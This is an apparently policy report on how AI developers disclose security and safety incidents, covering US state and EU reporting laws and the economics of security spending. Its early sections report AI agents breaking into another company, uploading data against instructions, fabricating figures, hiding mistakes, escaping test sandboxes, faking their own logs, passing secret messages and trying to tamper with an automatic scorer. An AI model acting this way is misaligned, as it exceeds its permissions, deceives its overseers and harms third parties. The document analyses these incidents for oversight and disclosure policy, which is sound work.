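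OpenAI said in its defence that the wiki case resembled misbehaviour it had already disclosed and that the industry has no standard for reporting such things. This is partly reasonable, since an agent that writes on an open wiki is a borderline security incident, and a company that published every oddity would make the serious ones harder to notice. But after the Hugging Face break-in, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and according to Ryan, it refused to answer. The lack of an industry standard does not explain that refusal. The European Commission later confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report on the wiki, but would not say when the report arrived.

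On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October, about eleven months before (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In some, agents moved information where it should not have gone, for example by uploading a workbook to a public website despite instructions to use only local files. In another, a model looked for other people's exposed access keys, then made up earnings figures when it could not find the real figures. In others, models concealed mistakes during training. These are all failures of control, but only some would interest a customer asking whether OpenAI can keep their data safe.

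OpenAI announced a voluntary disclosure procedure at the same time. Any employee can flag a case and can appeal to senior leadership if they disagree with a decision not to publish it. OpenAI promises to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those involving other companies, will take longer, and security or legal obligations can delay the details of any case. The deadlines should shorten delays like the one over the October incident, but they would not have bound OpenAI in a case like Hugging Face, where outsiders most needed to know.

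Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs and then reported them itself. This is the only case in the table in which a developer searched its old records and disclosed events that no outsider had already exposed. The company deserves some credit for that, although the Hugging Face affair had by then made such reviews hard to avoid.

A review of a developer's own tests will also miss what its models do in tests run by others. In cybersecurity tests run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, agents reportedly took 19 unapproved actions on the live internet, starting on 26 July. Some of the agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and others on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AI Incident Database's *Supply chains* attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Mythos 5. That does not show that Mythos 5 was the more dangerous model, because the comparison would require knowing how many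 runs each model had and what tasks it was trying to do.

### Tens of thousands of episodes

The same difficulty arises on a much larger scale with a figure published on 26 September. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for the news site Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had done something an outside evaluator would consider problematic. The sources said the total could grow well beyond that. In the preceding days, it had emerged that OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users and breached an Australian government website, and OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models.

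The number may be alarming, but it cannot be interpreted without knowing how many times the models ran. Mills's sources said that Anthropic and other companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. If there were 200,000 runs, 20,000 episodes would mean that a model misbehaved in at most one run in ten, and if there were two million, at most one in a hundred.

Severity matters just as much, and the total does not measure it. The total includes failed attempts as well as successful ones, and most of the episodes are not known to have caused any harm outside the companies. It also combines internal testing with real-world use, and some of the tests deliberately tried to make the models misbehave. If 20,000 attempts to get round a restriction all failed, that would be reassuring in one way, since the restriction held each time. The total would be the same if ten of them were successful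 break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, which would be a catastrophe.

It is also unclear what the companies count as one episode. The intrusion at Hugging Face involved 700 agents and left more than 17,000 events in the company's log, so it could be counted as 1, 700 or more than 17,000. The wiki case could be counted as one incident or 15,000 edits. Two teams could honestly report totals for the same summer that differ by a factor of ten thousand.

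Anthropic's documentation for its Opus 5.5 model reports that the model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs, in experiments where it could not complete the task without escaping. This number is more useful because it is a rate measured under described conditions, so another evaluator could repeat the experiment with a later model and see whether the rate had fallen. It is not an estimate for ordinary use, where most tasks can be completed without escaping.

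Even if OpenAI and Anthropic had together described a hundred episodes individually, that would be less than 1% of the total under investigation, going by the Axios count. Most of the rest are probably trivial, but outsiders have to take that on trust because the companies decide which ones to describe.

### Microsoft's account of its 2023 intrusion

Independent investigators rarely check a company's explanation of its own breach against the evidence. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and private experts, did so for Microsoft in 2024. The case did not involve an AI developer, but Microsoft is a large listed company with some of the best security investigators in the world, so its own account should have been among the most reliable of its kind.

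In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read email belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the American commerce secretary. They used a stolen signing key to forge digital passes that Microsoft's email service accepted. The State Department, one of the victims, noticed first and told Microsoft. In September 2023 Microsoft said that a computer crash in 2021 had left a copy of the key in a file, and that the hackers had probably taken it from there.

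The Board found that Microsoft had no evidence of any such file containing the key. Microsoft admitted to the Board in November 2023 that its published account was inaccurate, but did not correct it until March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked whether it planned to. Neither Microsoft nor the Board could establish how the hackers had obtained the key. For about six months, customers had read a specific and plausible account of a flaw that Microsoft said it had fixed, while the route the hackers used might still have been open.

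Microsoft may have believed its explanation of the breach when it published it, since investigators under pressure can easily settle on the best available theory. Leaving the explanation uncorrected is harder to excuse. The Board had no legal power to compel evidence and relied on its standing to keep asking until it got the correction. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the Board's members in January 2025.

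The case suggests that outsiders should trust some parts of a company's report more than others. Microsoft was wrong about the cause, which only Microsoft could investigate at the time. An error about whose email the hackers had read would have been easier to catch, because victims such as the State Department had their own records. There is a similar check on OpenAI's account of what its agents did inside Hugging Face, because Hugging Face kept its own logs and published first. There is no such check on OpenAI's explanation of why the June and July alerts did not stop the tests. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out, and confirming its claims was outside their remit.

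## What the law requires developers to report

OpenAI and Anthropic largely decided for themselves what to tell the public about their incidents. The law requires a report only in certain cases, depending on what kind of data an intruder took, whether anybody was harmed, or whether investors would care. Most of these reports go to a government office that keeps them confidential.

| Regime | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
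|---|---|---|---|---|
| State breach-notification laws (California's version) | An intruder obtains certain personal data | 30 days from discovery | The people affected, and the attorney general if there are more than 500 | The notice, on the attorney general's website |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | An anonymised yearly report from 2027 |
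| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The same | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | An anonymised yearly report from 2028 |
| Illinois's SB 315 (from 2027) | The same | 72 hours | The state's emergency agency and attorney general | An anonymised yearly report from 2029 |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | A "serious incident" | 2 to 15 days under the Code | The EU's AI Office | Nothing as a rule |
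| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 (listed companies) | A "material" cybersecurity incident | Four business days after the company judges it material | The securities regulator | The whole filing |
| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | A "substantial" cyber incident | 72 hours | The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA | Anonymised summaries |

### Personal data

Every American state requires companies to notify people when an intruder obtains certain personal data about them, such as a name and bank account number. Anyone can read the notices that California's attorney general posts, so these laws produce the most public record in the table after the securities rules. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* contrasts these laws with California's AI law, which requires a developer to report to a state office but not to the public.

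The trigger for notification has little to do with why a frontier developer's security matters to the rest of the world. These laws require a developer to notify everyone in a stolen billing database, but not to notify anyone if its most capable model is stolen. OpenAI's executives reportedly stayed quiet about the 2023 forum breach because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, a criterion close to the one in these laws.

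### Critical safety incidents

California's SB 53 (2025), in force since January 2026, was the first American law on the safety of frontier AI. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. All three cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and all three define a critical safety incident in the same way. It can be any of four things:

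- **Weight theft:** “unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights”, on the condition that this “results in death or bodily injury”.
- **Catastrophic harm:** an incident in which a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
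- **Loss of control:** a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The injury condition makes the weight-theft category nearly useless as a warning. A thief would run the stolen model on other machines, where the developer cannot observe who uses it, and harm would probably come months after the theft. The theft becomes reportable only after the harm that an early report might have helped prevent, and the developer must still learn that its model was involved before it can report.

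An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act had a more useful reporting rule than the final one. It covered the compromise or release of model weights if that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. Under that wording, developers would probably have had to immediately report a foreign intelligence service's theft of a dangerous model. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, aligned key definitions with California's, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The shared definitions do spare developers from applying a different test in each state.

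New York kept a shorter deadline than California for reporting critical safety incidents. California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe one has happened, so they cannot wait to finish investigating. In all three states, developers have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

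The reports can be very short. The developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" describing it. The states' reporting forms also include a question about whether the incident involved internal use of a model. None of the three laws requires the developer to explain how the intruder got in, how long the intrusion lasted or who noticed it. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million in New York or Illinois, and up to $3 million for later violations. For a company as large as Anthropic, the embarrassment would probably matter more than the fine.

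### Whether the Hugging Face break-in qualified

Soon after OpenAI's first statement about Hugging Face, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argued in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the state laws might not have required OpenAI to report the break-in. Because it had caused no deaths, injuries or enormous losses, only the deception category could apply, and several conditions must all be met for it to do so.

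For this requirement to apply, the models must have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. They had bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information, which might count as deception. But they might just have used every available means to solve the task, and in July nothing public showed whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI's agents were being tested, but the test was meant to measure their hacking skill on set tasks in a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena thought this requirement was arguably met because the test wasn't designed to provoke an attack on a real company.

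Finally, the incident must have demonstrated “materially increased catastrophic risk”, which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest requirement to meet. Most improvements in a model's abilities increase the possible consequences of its actions, and an incident with limited financial damage and no injuries seemed far from mass death or destruction. They concluded that the laws arguably did not apply, which is weaker than saying that OpenAI was exempt.

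KQED goes further, reporting that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading is closer to the text, because the exclusion appears only in the deception category and covers only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour.

Evidence published in August strengthened the case for reporting. The agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, and many had the goal of tricking or tampering with the automatic scorer. That looks much more like deception than the facts available in July. Arnold and Llerena also seem to give too much weight to the lack of injuries. Only the deception category, of the four, depends on risk instead of harm. The fact that 700 agents escaped their developer's control to attack another company is fair evidence of an increased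 risk of something worse. A regulator could reasonably have decided by the end of August that OpenAI owed California a report.

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said that the incident “did not meet the threshold”. He spoke before the outside investigators' report came out later that month. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

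The office later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover all the security incidents an AI developer might have. There is a reasonable case for this limit. By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of model misbehaviour, and a state office that received a report on each would struggle to find the few that mattered. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for building rules around demonstrated risks rather than hypothetical harms. A broad duty could also lead developers to monitor less, because they would have to report whatever they found. That would lower d, the share of breaches they detect.

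Arnold and Llerena acknowledge the burden but think such brief reports can cover a wider range of incidents with little effort. States could then reserve the narrow triggers for more detailed disclosures. They would base reporting on whether an incident is likely to change what governments or the public understand about the risks, for example because it was unexpected or showed that a safeguard had failed. Companies could report less urgent incidents periodically, perhaps in anonymised and aggregated form.

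They would also require a report whenever somebody steals a model, even if nobody is hurt. The objection about too many reports barely applies here, because thefts of frontier weights should be rare. If a developer had several to report in a year, the thefts would be a much bigger problem than the paperwork.

In August, OpenAI proposed a different change to California's SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). The change would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, including conduct that “could bypass a third party’s security controls” and expose that party's confidential information. This wording fits the Hugging Face break-in well, but it would not cover an outsider stealing OpenAI's own weights, because the victim would be OpenAI, not a third party. OpenAI also asked for stronger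 cybersecurity protections throughout model development, mainly to stop models from bypassing internal controls.

In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment on implementing SB 53, still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents as one of the things California needed to do.

### The European duty

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them “without undue delay” to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, such as a death, serious damage to property or the environment, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

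The accompanying Code of Practice is more useful on theft. Developers can voluntarily follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, xAI has signed its chapter on safety and security, and Meta has declined to sign. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The Code expressly counts copying model weights out of the developer's systems as a cybersecurity breach, including when the model itself copies them, and even if nobody is hurt.

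The Code also calls for much more information than the American state laws do. Signatories describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause, update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. A customer choosing between two developers would learn a lot from comparing reports of this quality.

That customer will not normally see them, because the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. When the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported the German wiki incident, it would not give the date. Arnold and Llerena point out that the Act lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with authorities outside the EU, if they first agree on how to protect it. American officials might therefore learn about an American developer's breach from the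 Commission, but customers would not.

### Critical infrastructure

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) may eventually give the American government a similar view. Congress passed it in 2022, but companies have no duty to report under it until the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues a final rule. Companies that run essential services will then have 72 hours to report a substantial incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. In July 2026, SC Media reported that CISA had missed its legal deadline and expected to finish the rule in September (*CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*). CISA has since sent the rule to the White House budget office (Wiley, *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*), where it was still awaiting review on 10 November (Mascellino,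 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

Nobody can be sure that the rule will cover frontier developers until CISA publishes it. The agency's 2024 draft applied to larger companies in sixteen sectors, including information technology, so it would probably have covered a company of OpenAI's size. The draft also required companies to report a substantial loss of confidentiality, even if nobody was injured and service was not interrupted. Theft of a frontier model's weights would fit that description very well. The public would still learn little, because the Act exempts individual reports from freedom-of-information requests and CISA will publish only anonymised findings.

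### What listing changes

Companies with shares on an American stock exchange must publicly disclose material cybersecurity incidents, a duty OpenAI does not have. Under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for announcing important events to investors, a company must disclose an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. It must make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. The public filing describes the incident's nature, scope and timing and its likely effect on the company, but may leave out technical details that would interfere with the company's response.

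Anthropic took on this duty when it went public in November 2026. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX also have it, and it covers the AI developers they own. The rule does lead companies to disclose breaches, sometimes even ones they doubt are material. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that Russian state hackers had read senior employees' email. It did so a week after detecting the intrusion, although it had found no material effect on its operations.

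An incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. This is a sensible test for protecting shareholders, but it can leave out incidents that matter a great deal to other people. If criminals used a stolen model to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients would suffer most of the harm. That harm would count towards materiality only to the extent that it hurt the developer through lawsuits, new regulation or lost customers.

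The developer's size matters too. RAND put the cost of training Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million, around 0.2% of the roughly $100 billion in profit that Alphabet earned in 2024. A rival with the stolen model could do far more damage than that, and the regulator tells companies to consider more than the numbers. But Anthropic has little to sell except its models, so Alphabet could more easily argue that losing one model was immaterial, even if the danger to the public were the same.

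Item 1.05 also fits model-caused incidents poorly. It covers unauthorised events on or through a company's systems that endanger those systems or the information in them. OpenAI's agents seized control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. If OpenAI were listed, that incident would meet the definition, but the company would have to report it only if it were material. An incident in which a model entered only another company's systems might not meet the definition. The rule also doesn't require companies to report attacks that nearly succeeded but did no material damage, although these can be excellent evidence about a defence.

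The US attorney general can delay a filing that would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, initially for up to 30 days and in extraordinary cases for up to 120 days in total. A foreign state's theft of a frontier model could plausibly qualify. The government might have good reason for secrecy while it investigates, but the public would then wait longest to learn about one of the most serious kinds of breach.

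Listed companies must also describe in each annual report how they assess and manage cybersecurity risks and who is responsible, and state whether any of these risks have materially affected the company or are reasonably likely to. This is mostly process evidence. A company does not have to give its security budget, the number of intrusions it suffered or the results of its tests. Anthropic did not have to include this description in its prospectus, so its first will come with its first annual report, in 2027.

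The October 2026 prospectus warned investors about attackers who use AI, but such a warning does not show how well Anthropic has resisted them. It would be equally accurate whether a developer's defences were excellent or terrible.

Securities law partly limits a company's use of general warnings to conceal security problems it knows about. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet over filings that presented data-security risks as hypothetical when the company already knew of a flaw exposing users' data. In 2024 the technology company Unisys paid $4 million to settle similar charges from the regulator. It had described its cyber risks as hypothetical while knowing of two intrusions that had taken gigabytes of data. A developer that knew somebody had stolen its best model therefore could not safely tell investors only that a theft "could" occur. But the law does not help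 investors learn of a theft the company has not noticed, and it does little to help them learn of one the company has reasonably judged immaterial.

OpenAI's draft registration document is confidential, and the regulator's rules don't require the company to publish it until 15 days before it starts presenting its offering to investors. OpenAI sells shares privately, so the ban on securities fraud already applies to it, but it need not publish what it tells private investors about breaches.

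### Stolen weights, no personal data and nobody hurt

Suppose a developer finds in March 2027 that an outsider has copied the weights of its best unreleased model. The thief took no customer records and, as far as anyone knows, has not used the model to hurt people. RAND's upper security levels are meant to prevent this kind of theft.

State breach-notification laws would not apply if a thief took only a model's weights. A lawyer might argue that the theft included personal data, since a language model can memorise scraps of it from its training text. That argument looks weak, because these laws cover specific kinds of records, and few people would regard a file of weights as one.

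SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would not require a report either. The weight-theft and loss-of-control categories do not apply because nobody was injured. The deception category covers a model's behaviour, but a person stole the weights. The catastrophic-harm category includes intangible property, and a frontier model could well be worth more than $1 billion, but the model itself must have done something, such as evading control. None of the three laws counts a fall in the value of the company's shares. If the model had copied itself out, the catastrophic-harm and deception categories could arguably apply, though the developer would still have its original copy and could say it had lost no property.

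Developers that sign the European Code of Practice commit to telling the AI Office within five days about breaches involving their models, which presumably include the theft of a model. Meta has not signed and could argue that the AI Act requires a report only if the theft leads to one of the harms the Act lists. If CIRCIA's final rule resembles the draft and has taken effect by the time of the theft, the developer would also have to report it to CISA within 72 hours. Neither report would normally become public.

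The public would be most likely to learn about the theft from a Form 8-K. Anthropic would probably have to file one, because losing its best model to a competitor would plainly matter to its investors. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX could more easily argue that the loss was immaterial. OpenAI would not have to file one if it had still not listed, so its customers could infer nothing from the absence of a filing. Anthropic's customers could infer a little, though the company might also not have filed because it had missed the theft or obtained a delay.

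None of these laws would prevent a developer from announcing the theft voluntarily, although a contract or a police investigation might. They do make lying riskier. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that knew of the theft and publicly claimed that nobody had ever stolen its weights might break that rule, but one that said nothing probably would not.

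The law requires even less reporting when research secrets are stolen. The weight-theft category covers only weights, so it would not include a repeat of the 2023 forum breach, even if someone eventually came to harm. Such a breach might still count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the European Code, or as material if the developer is a listed company, but both depend on how much the developer thinks the secrets were worth.

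### Who can read the reports

Developers report critical safety incidents to California through a confidential online portal, which members of the public can also use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The two researchers who found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki could have used it. SB 53 exempts developers' reports from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist cannot obtain one through a records request, and New York and Illinois have similar exemptions. A developer can still publish its own report, so a company that keeps one private has usually chosen to.

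California's Office of Emergency Services or attorney general may send an incident report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. Arnold and Llerena worry more about developers' confidential assessments of the models they use internally. Some state laws restrict sharing these assessments, even though they may contain early signs of danger that federal officials are better placed to act on.

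Redaction rights apply to a different set of documents, the safety frameworks and model reports that the state laws require developers to publish. A developer may remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. This is better than silent omission because readers can see that something is missing. But the developer makes the first judgment about what is necessary, and the cybersecurity exception could cover nearly every result that would help an outsider judge its defences.

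From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also produce a yearly report of anonymised and aggregated information on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so the office can either publish too little for readers to learn much or enough for them to guess which company was involved. Aggregation would work well for car accidents, where thousands of cases can reveal a pattern without identifying any driver. The law also requires the office to leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

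Even a report of zero incidents would be hard to interpret. The state has said that the Hugging Face break-in, the most severe incident OpenAI has ever seen, did not qualify as a critical safety incident, so the first yearly report could truthfully show none for that year. It could also show none if every developer in California had its model weights stolen, as long as nobody was hurt.

### Federal bills

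Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI. Bills such as the FRONTIER Act are pending, but sponsors will have to reintroduce any that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The federal government has opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. OpenAI wants a national law with mandatory safety standards and expects the best chance of passing one to come in early 2027, The Next Web reports.

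A federal reporting duty could replace the state ones without any state repealing its law. All three laws allow officials to recognise a federal rule whose reporting requirements are equivalent or stricter, and developers could then meet the state's reporting duty by following the federal rule. For Illinois to recognise it, the federal rule would also have to require equivalent independent audits. New York would still get a copy of every incident report that developers sent to federal authorities under the rule, but California could recognise a federal rule under which it receives nothing. Because the state laws set the standard for equivalence, a federal rule could qualify while keeping the same injury condition for stolen weights.

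## What security spending can and cannot show

Outsiders who cannot see how well a developer's defences work might ask how much it spends on them. American law does not require even listed companies to publish that amount. Anthropic has published some staffing figures, which give an idea of how much outsiders could learn from a security budget.

### Published figures

Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2024) reported that around 8% of employees worked in "security-adjacent areas", a share the company expected to grow. The company's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), estimated that meeting ASL-3, its standard for protecting model weights against most non-state attackers, would take "roughly 5-10% of employees".

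The 8% is a count, while the range is only what Anthropic expected. The share could have fallen by more than a third from 8% and stayed within that range. "Security-adjacent" is also a loose term that could cover an engineer who maintains the login system, a guard at the office door or a lawyer who vets suppliers. A customer could compare the 8% with a figure from OpenAI or Google DeepMind only if the companies counted the same jobs.

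Anthropic dropped the range when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives neither a staffing share nor a budget. It says that specific lists of required controls had proved too rigid. That is a fair reason not to fix a headcount in advance, but it does not explain why the company stopped publishing the actual number. The summary of later revisions in Anthropic (2026), up to version 3.3 in May, mentions no change on staffing.

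Anthropic's February risk report lists ten notable controls for protecting weights, such as hardware keys for logging in, but not what they cost or how many people run them. In the report, Anthropic admits that defending against the most capable states and sophisticated insiders would require "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Readers can't tell from this whether the shortfall is closer to $50 million or $5 billion.

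As of October 2026, the company's public roadmap of safety goals also has no budget or headcount. It does record that in May, Anthropic postponed the first phase of an experiment with extreme security measures by four and a half months to speed up a long list of more ordinary improvements. That choice seems sensible, since attackers look for the weakest point, but outsiders cannot tell how many people or how much money it involved.

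### Costs outside the security budget

Even a precise dollar figure would leave out much of the burden of security, because no security budget would record how much lost productivity slows research. Anthropic, for example, requires a second employee to approve any request for access to the weights. The security team may need a few weeks to build the approval tool, but researchers will then interrupt each other to use it for years. In 2024 Anthropic expected ASL-3 to change "every aspect of employees' day-to-day workflows". Most of the effort in its 2026 experiment with extreme security went into prototype environments for measuring how much such measures would reduce productivity.

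Other security costs are probably included in Anthropic's bill for computing power. Its cloud providers guard the buildings, and it uses their features to stop anyone from writing weights to unapproved storage. Anthropic is now building data centres of its own, and in October it added their physical security to its goals. Its security spending could therefore rise sharply, even if the weights were no safer than before, because it has taken over a job its suppliers used to do.

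The share of staff who work in security also depends on how many other people a company employs. If a developer with 1,000 employees has 80 in security and then hires 1,000 salespeople, the share falls from 8% to 4% even though nobody has left the security team.

AI is also making headcounts less informative. In February 2026 Anthropic was using a Claude model to check some of the code edits and commands that its coding assistant produced for employees. The model flagged about 10,000 cases a week. Other models filtered out common false alarms and summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. This work might once have needed a large team, but it would add at most one person to a headcount.

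### The Gordon–Loeb model

Even if an outsider knew exactly what a developer spent, she would need to know why it had chosen that amount. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, set out a simple model of the choice. It has four quantities:

- v is the chance that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more on security.
- z is the extra amount the company spends.
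- S(z,v) is the chance that an attack succeeds after that spending.
- L is what a breach would cost the company, multiplied by the chance that somebody attacks. The examples below assume that an attack is certain, so L is simply the cost of a breach.

The company chooses z to make the following as large as possible:

[v − S(z,v)]L − z

The first part is the expected loss that the spending prevents, and z is its cost. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar prevents less loss than the one before, and that no finite amount makes vulnerable information perfectly safe. The company should therefore spend until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss, and accept the risk that remains.

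To get numbers out of the model, one has to choose a formula for S. A simple one from the paper is S = v/(αz + 1), where a higher α means that each dollar buys more protection. The best amount to spend is then:

z = (√(vαL) − 1)/α

Suppose, for illustration, that v is 0.2, α is 0.1 per million dollars, and the theft of a model would cost its developer $1 billion. The first million dollars cuts the chance of a breach from 20% to about 18.2%, which is clearly worthwhile because it prevents about $18 million of expected loss. Each further million prevents less. With L at 1,000 million, vαL is 20 and its square root is about 4.47, so the company should stop at about $35 million. The remaining chance of a breach is 0.2/4.47, or about 4.5%.

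That budget is 17% of the $200 million that the company would expect to lose if it spent nothing. Gordon and Loeb proved that, for the two families of formulas they studied, the best budget never exceeds about 37% of this expected loss. They left open whether the limit holds for every formula that meets their assumptions. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* shows that it doesn't, giving formulas that meet all the assumptions and justify spending up to 50%. Relaxing one technical condition allows the figure to get arbitrarily close to 100%. Willemson also saw no reason to think that either original family describes a real system. The 37% limit is therefore a poor test of whether a developer spends enough.

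### Losses that fall on other people

A more robust lesson from the model is that a company concerned only with its own losses will base its security budget on those alone. Much of the damage from a stolen AI model could fall on people who have no say in the developer's budget.

Suppose the theft in the example would cost society $100 billion, including the developer's $1 billion. The same formula now justifies spending about $437 million, which would leave a 0.45% chance of a breach, a tenth of the earlier figure. The extra $402 million would reduce society's expected loss by about $4 billion but the company's own by only $40 million. A company that cared only about its profits would not spend it.

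Economists call harm of this kind an externality. In 2015 Gordon and colleagues published a modified version of the model to study how much private firms underinvest in security because of externalities. The American think tank R Street lists the paper in its cybersecurity bibliography (2019).

The $437 million is probably too low even on the example's own assumptions. Gordon and Loeb treat the company as neutral about risk, meaning it regards a 1% chance of losing $100 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $1 billion. A more cautious company would spend more. They say this neutrality becomes unrealistic for catastrophic losses and that their model is not meant for protecting national or public assets.

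The public's losses could be far more than a hundred times the developer's. A developer cannot lose much more than it is worth, but Nolan reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its technology. Those risks have many sources besides stolen weights, but a theft could contribute to some of them.

Anthropic could afford to spend much more than the example requires. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company had $131 billion on hand, and $437 million is about a third of one percent of that. It is less clear whether Anthropic would choose to spend more. The model leaves out motives other than profit, and Anthropic's founders, who keep control of the company through a special share, could decide to spend more than its own losses justify. But Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the company's willingness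 to make real sacrifices for safety. The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from the stronger protections it recommends for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to alone. It reasonably argues that careful developers might fall behind while the least careful ones set the pace, but this still means that competition limits what each company will spend.

### Comparing spending with breaches

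Simply comparing companies' security spending with how often they are breached could give a badly misleading picture of what the spending is worth, as the Gordon–Loeb model shows. In the table below, each company would lose $1 billion from a breach and spends the amount that is best for it.

| Company | Initial chance of a breach (v) | Protection per million dollars (α) | Spending | Remaining chance of a breach |
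|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 20% | 0.1 | $35 million | 4.5% |
| More vulnerable at the start | 80% | 0.1 | $79 million | 8.9% |
| More skilful at security | 20% | 1 | $13 million | 1.4% |
| Less skilful at security | 20% | 0.01 | $41 million | 14% |

A customer who chose the company with the largest security budget would be choosing one six times as likely to suffer a breach as the company with the smallest budget. A researcher with data on the four companies in the table might conclude that security spending causes breaches, although every dollar they spent reduced their risk.

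In real data, timing would make spending even harder to interpret. A company that has just been breached pays for investigators, new credentials and often a bigger security team, so a high budget this year may result from a failure last year. A company that spends more on monitoring may also detect, and therefore report, more of its breaches.

Gordon and Loeb concluded too much from breach figures. They cite a survey in which 91% of respondents had detected a breach in the previous twelve months, with losses averaging over $2 million among those who gave an estimate. They write that many firms therefore appear not to invest enough. That may be true, but these figures do not relate breaches to spending, and in Gordon and Loeb's own model a company that spends the ideal amount still suffers some breaches.

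A convincing study would follow the same companies for years, measure their spending before each breach, and allow for how attractive each one was to attackers. That might be possible with thousands of hospitals or shops, but there are too few frontier developers. Results from hospitals would mostly concern ordinary criminals, not the attackers that RAND's upper security levels address.

### A very low figure

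The best argument for publishing security budgets is that a very low figure would be informative, even though a high one would not. Some protections have a minimum cost. Keeping one person on watch around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs before holidays and illness. A developer with three security employees and no outside contractors could not keep that watch unless it had automated the work. Its customers could reasonably dismiss any claim that it would stop RAND's SL4 attacker, an operation with 100 specialists and a year to work.

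A company with a low security budget could already be secure. In Gordon and Loeb's second family of formulas, protecting very vulnerable information becomes extremely expensive, so a company should spend nothing extra if its information is either very safe already or nearly impossible to protect. In one of their examples, with a possible loss of $400,000, extra spending is worthwhile only when the information's vulnerability is between roughly 10% and 70%.

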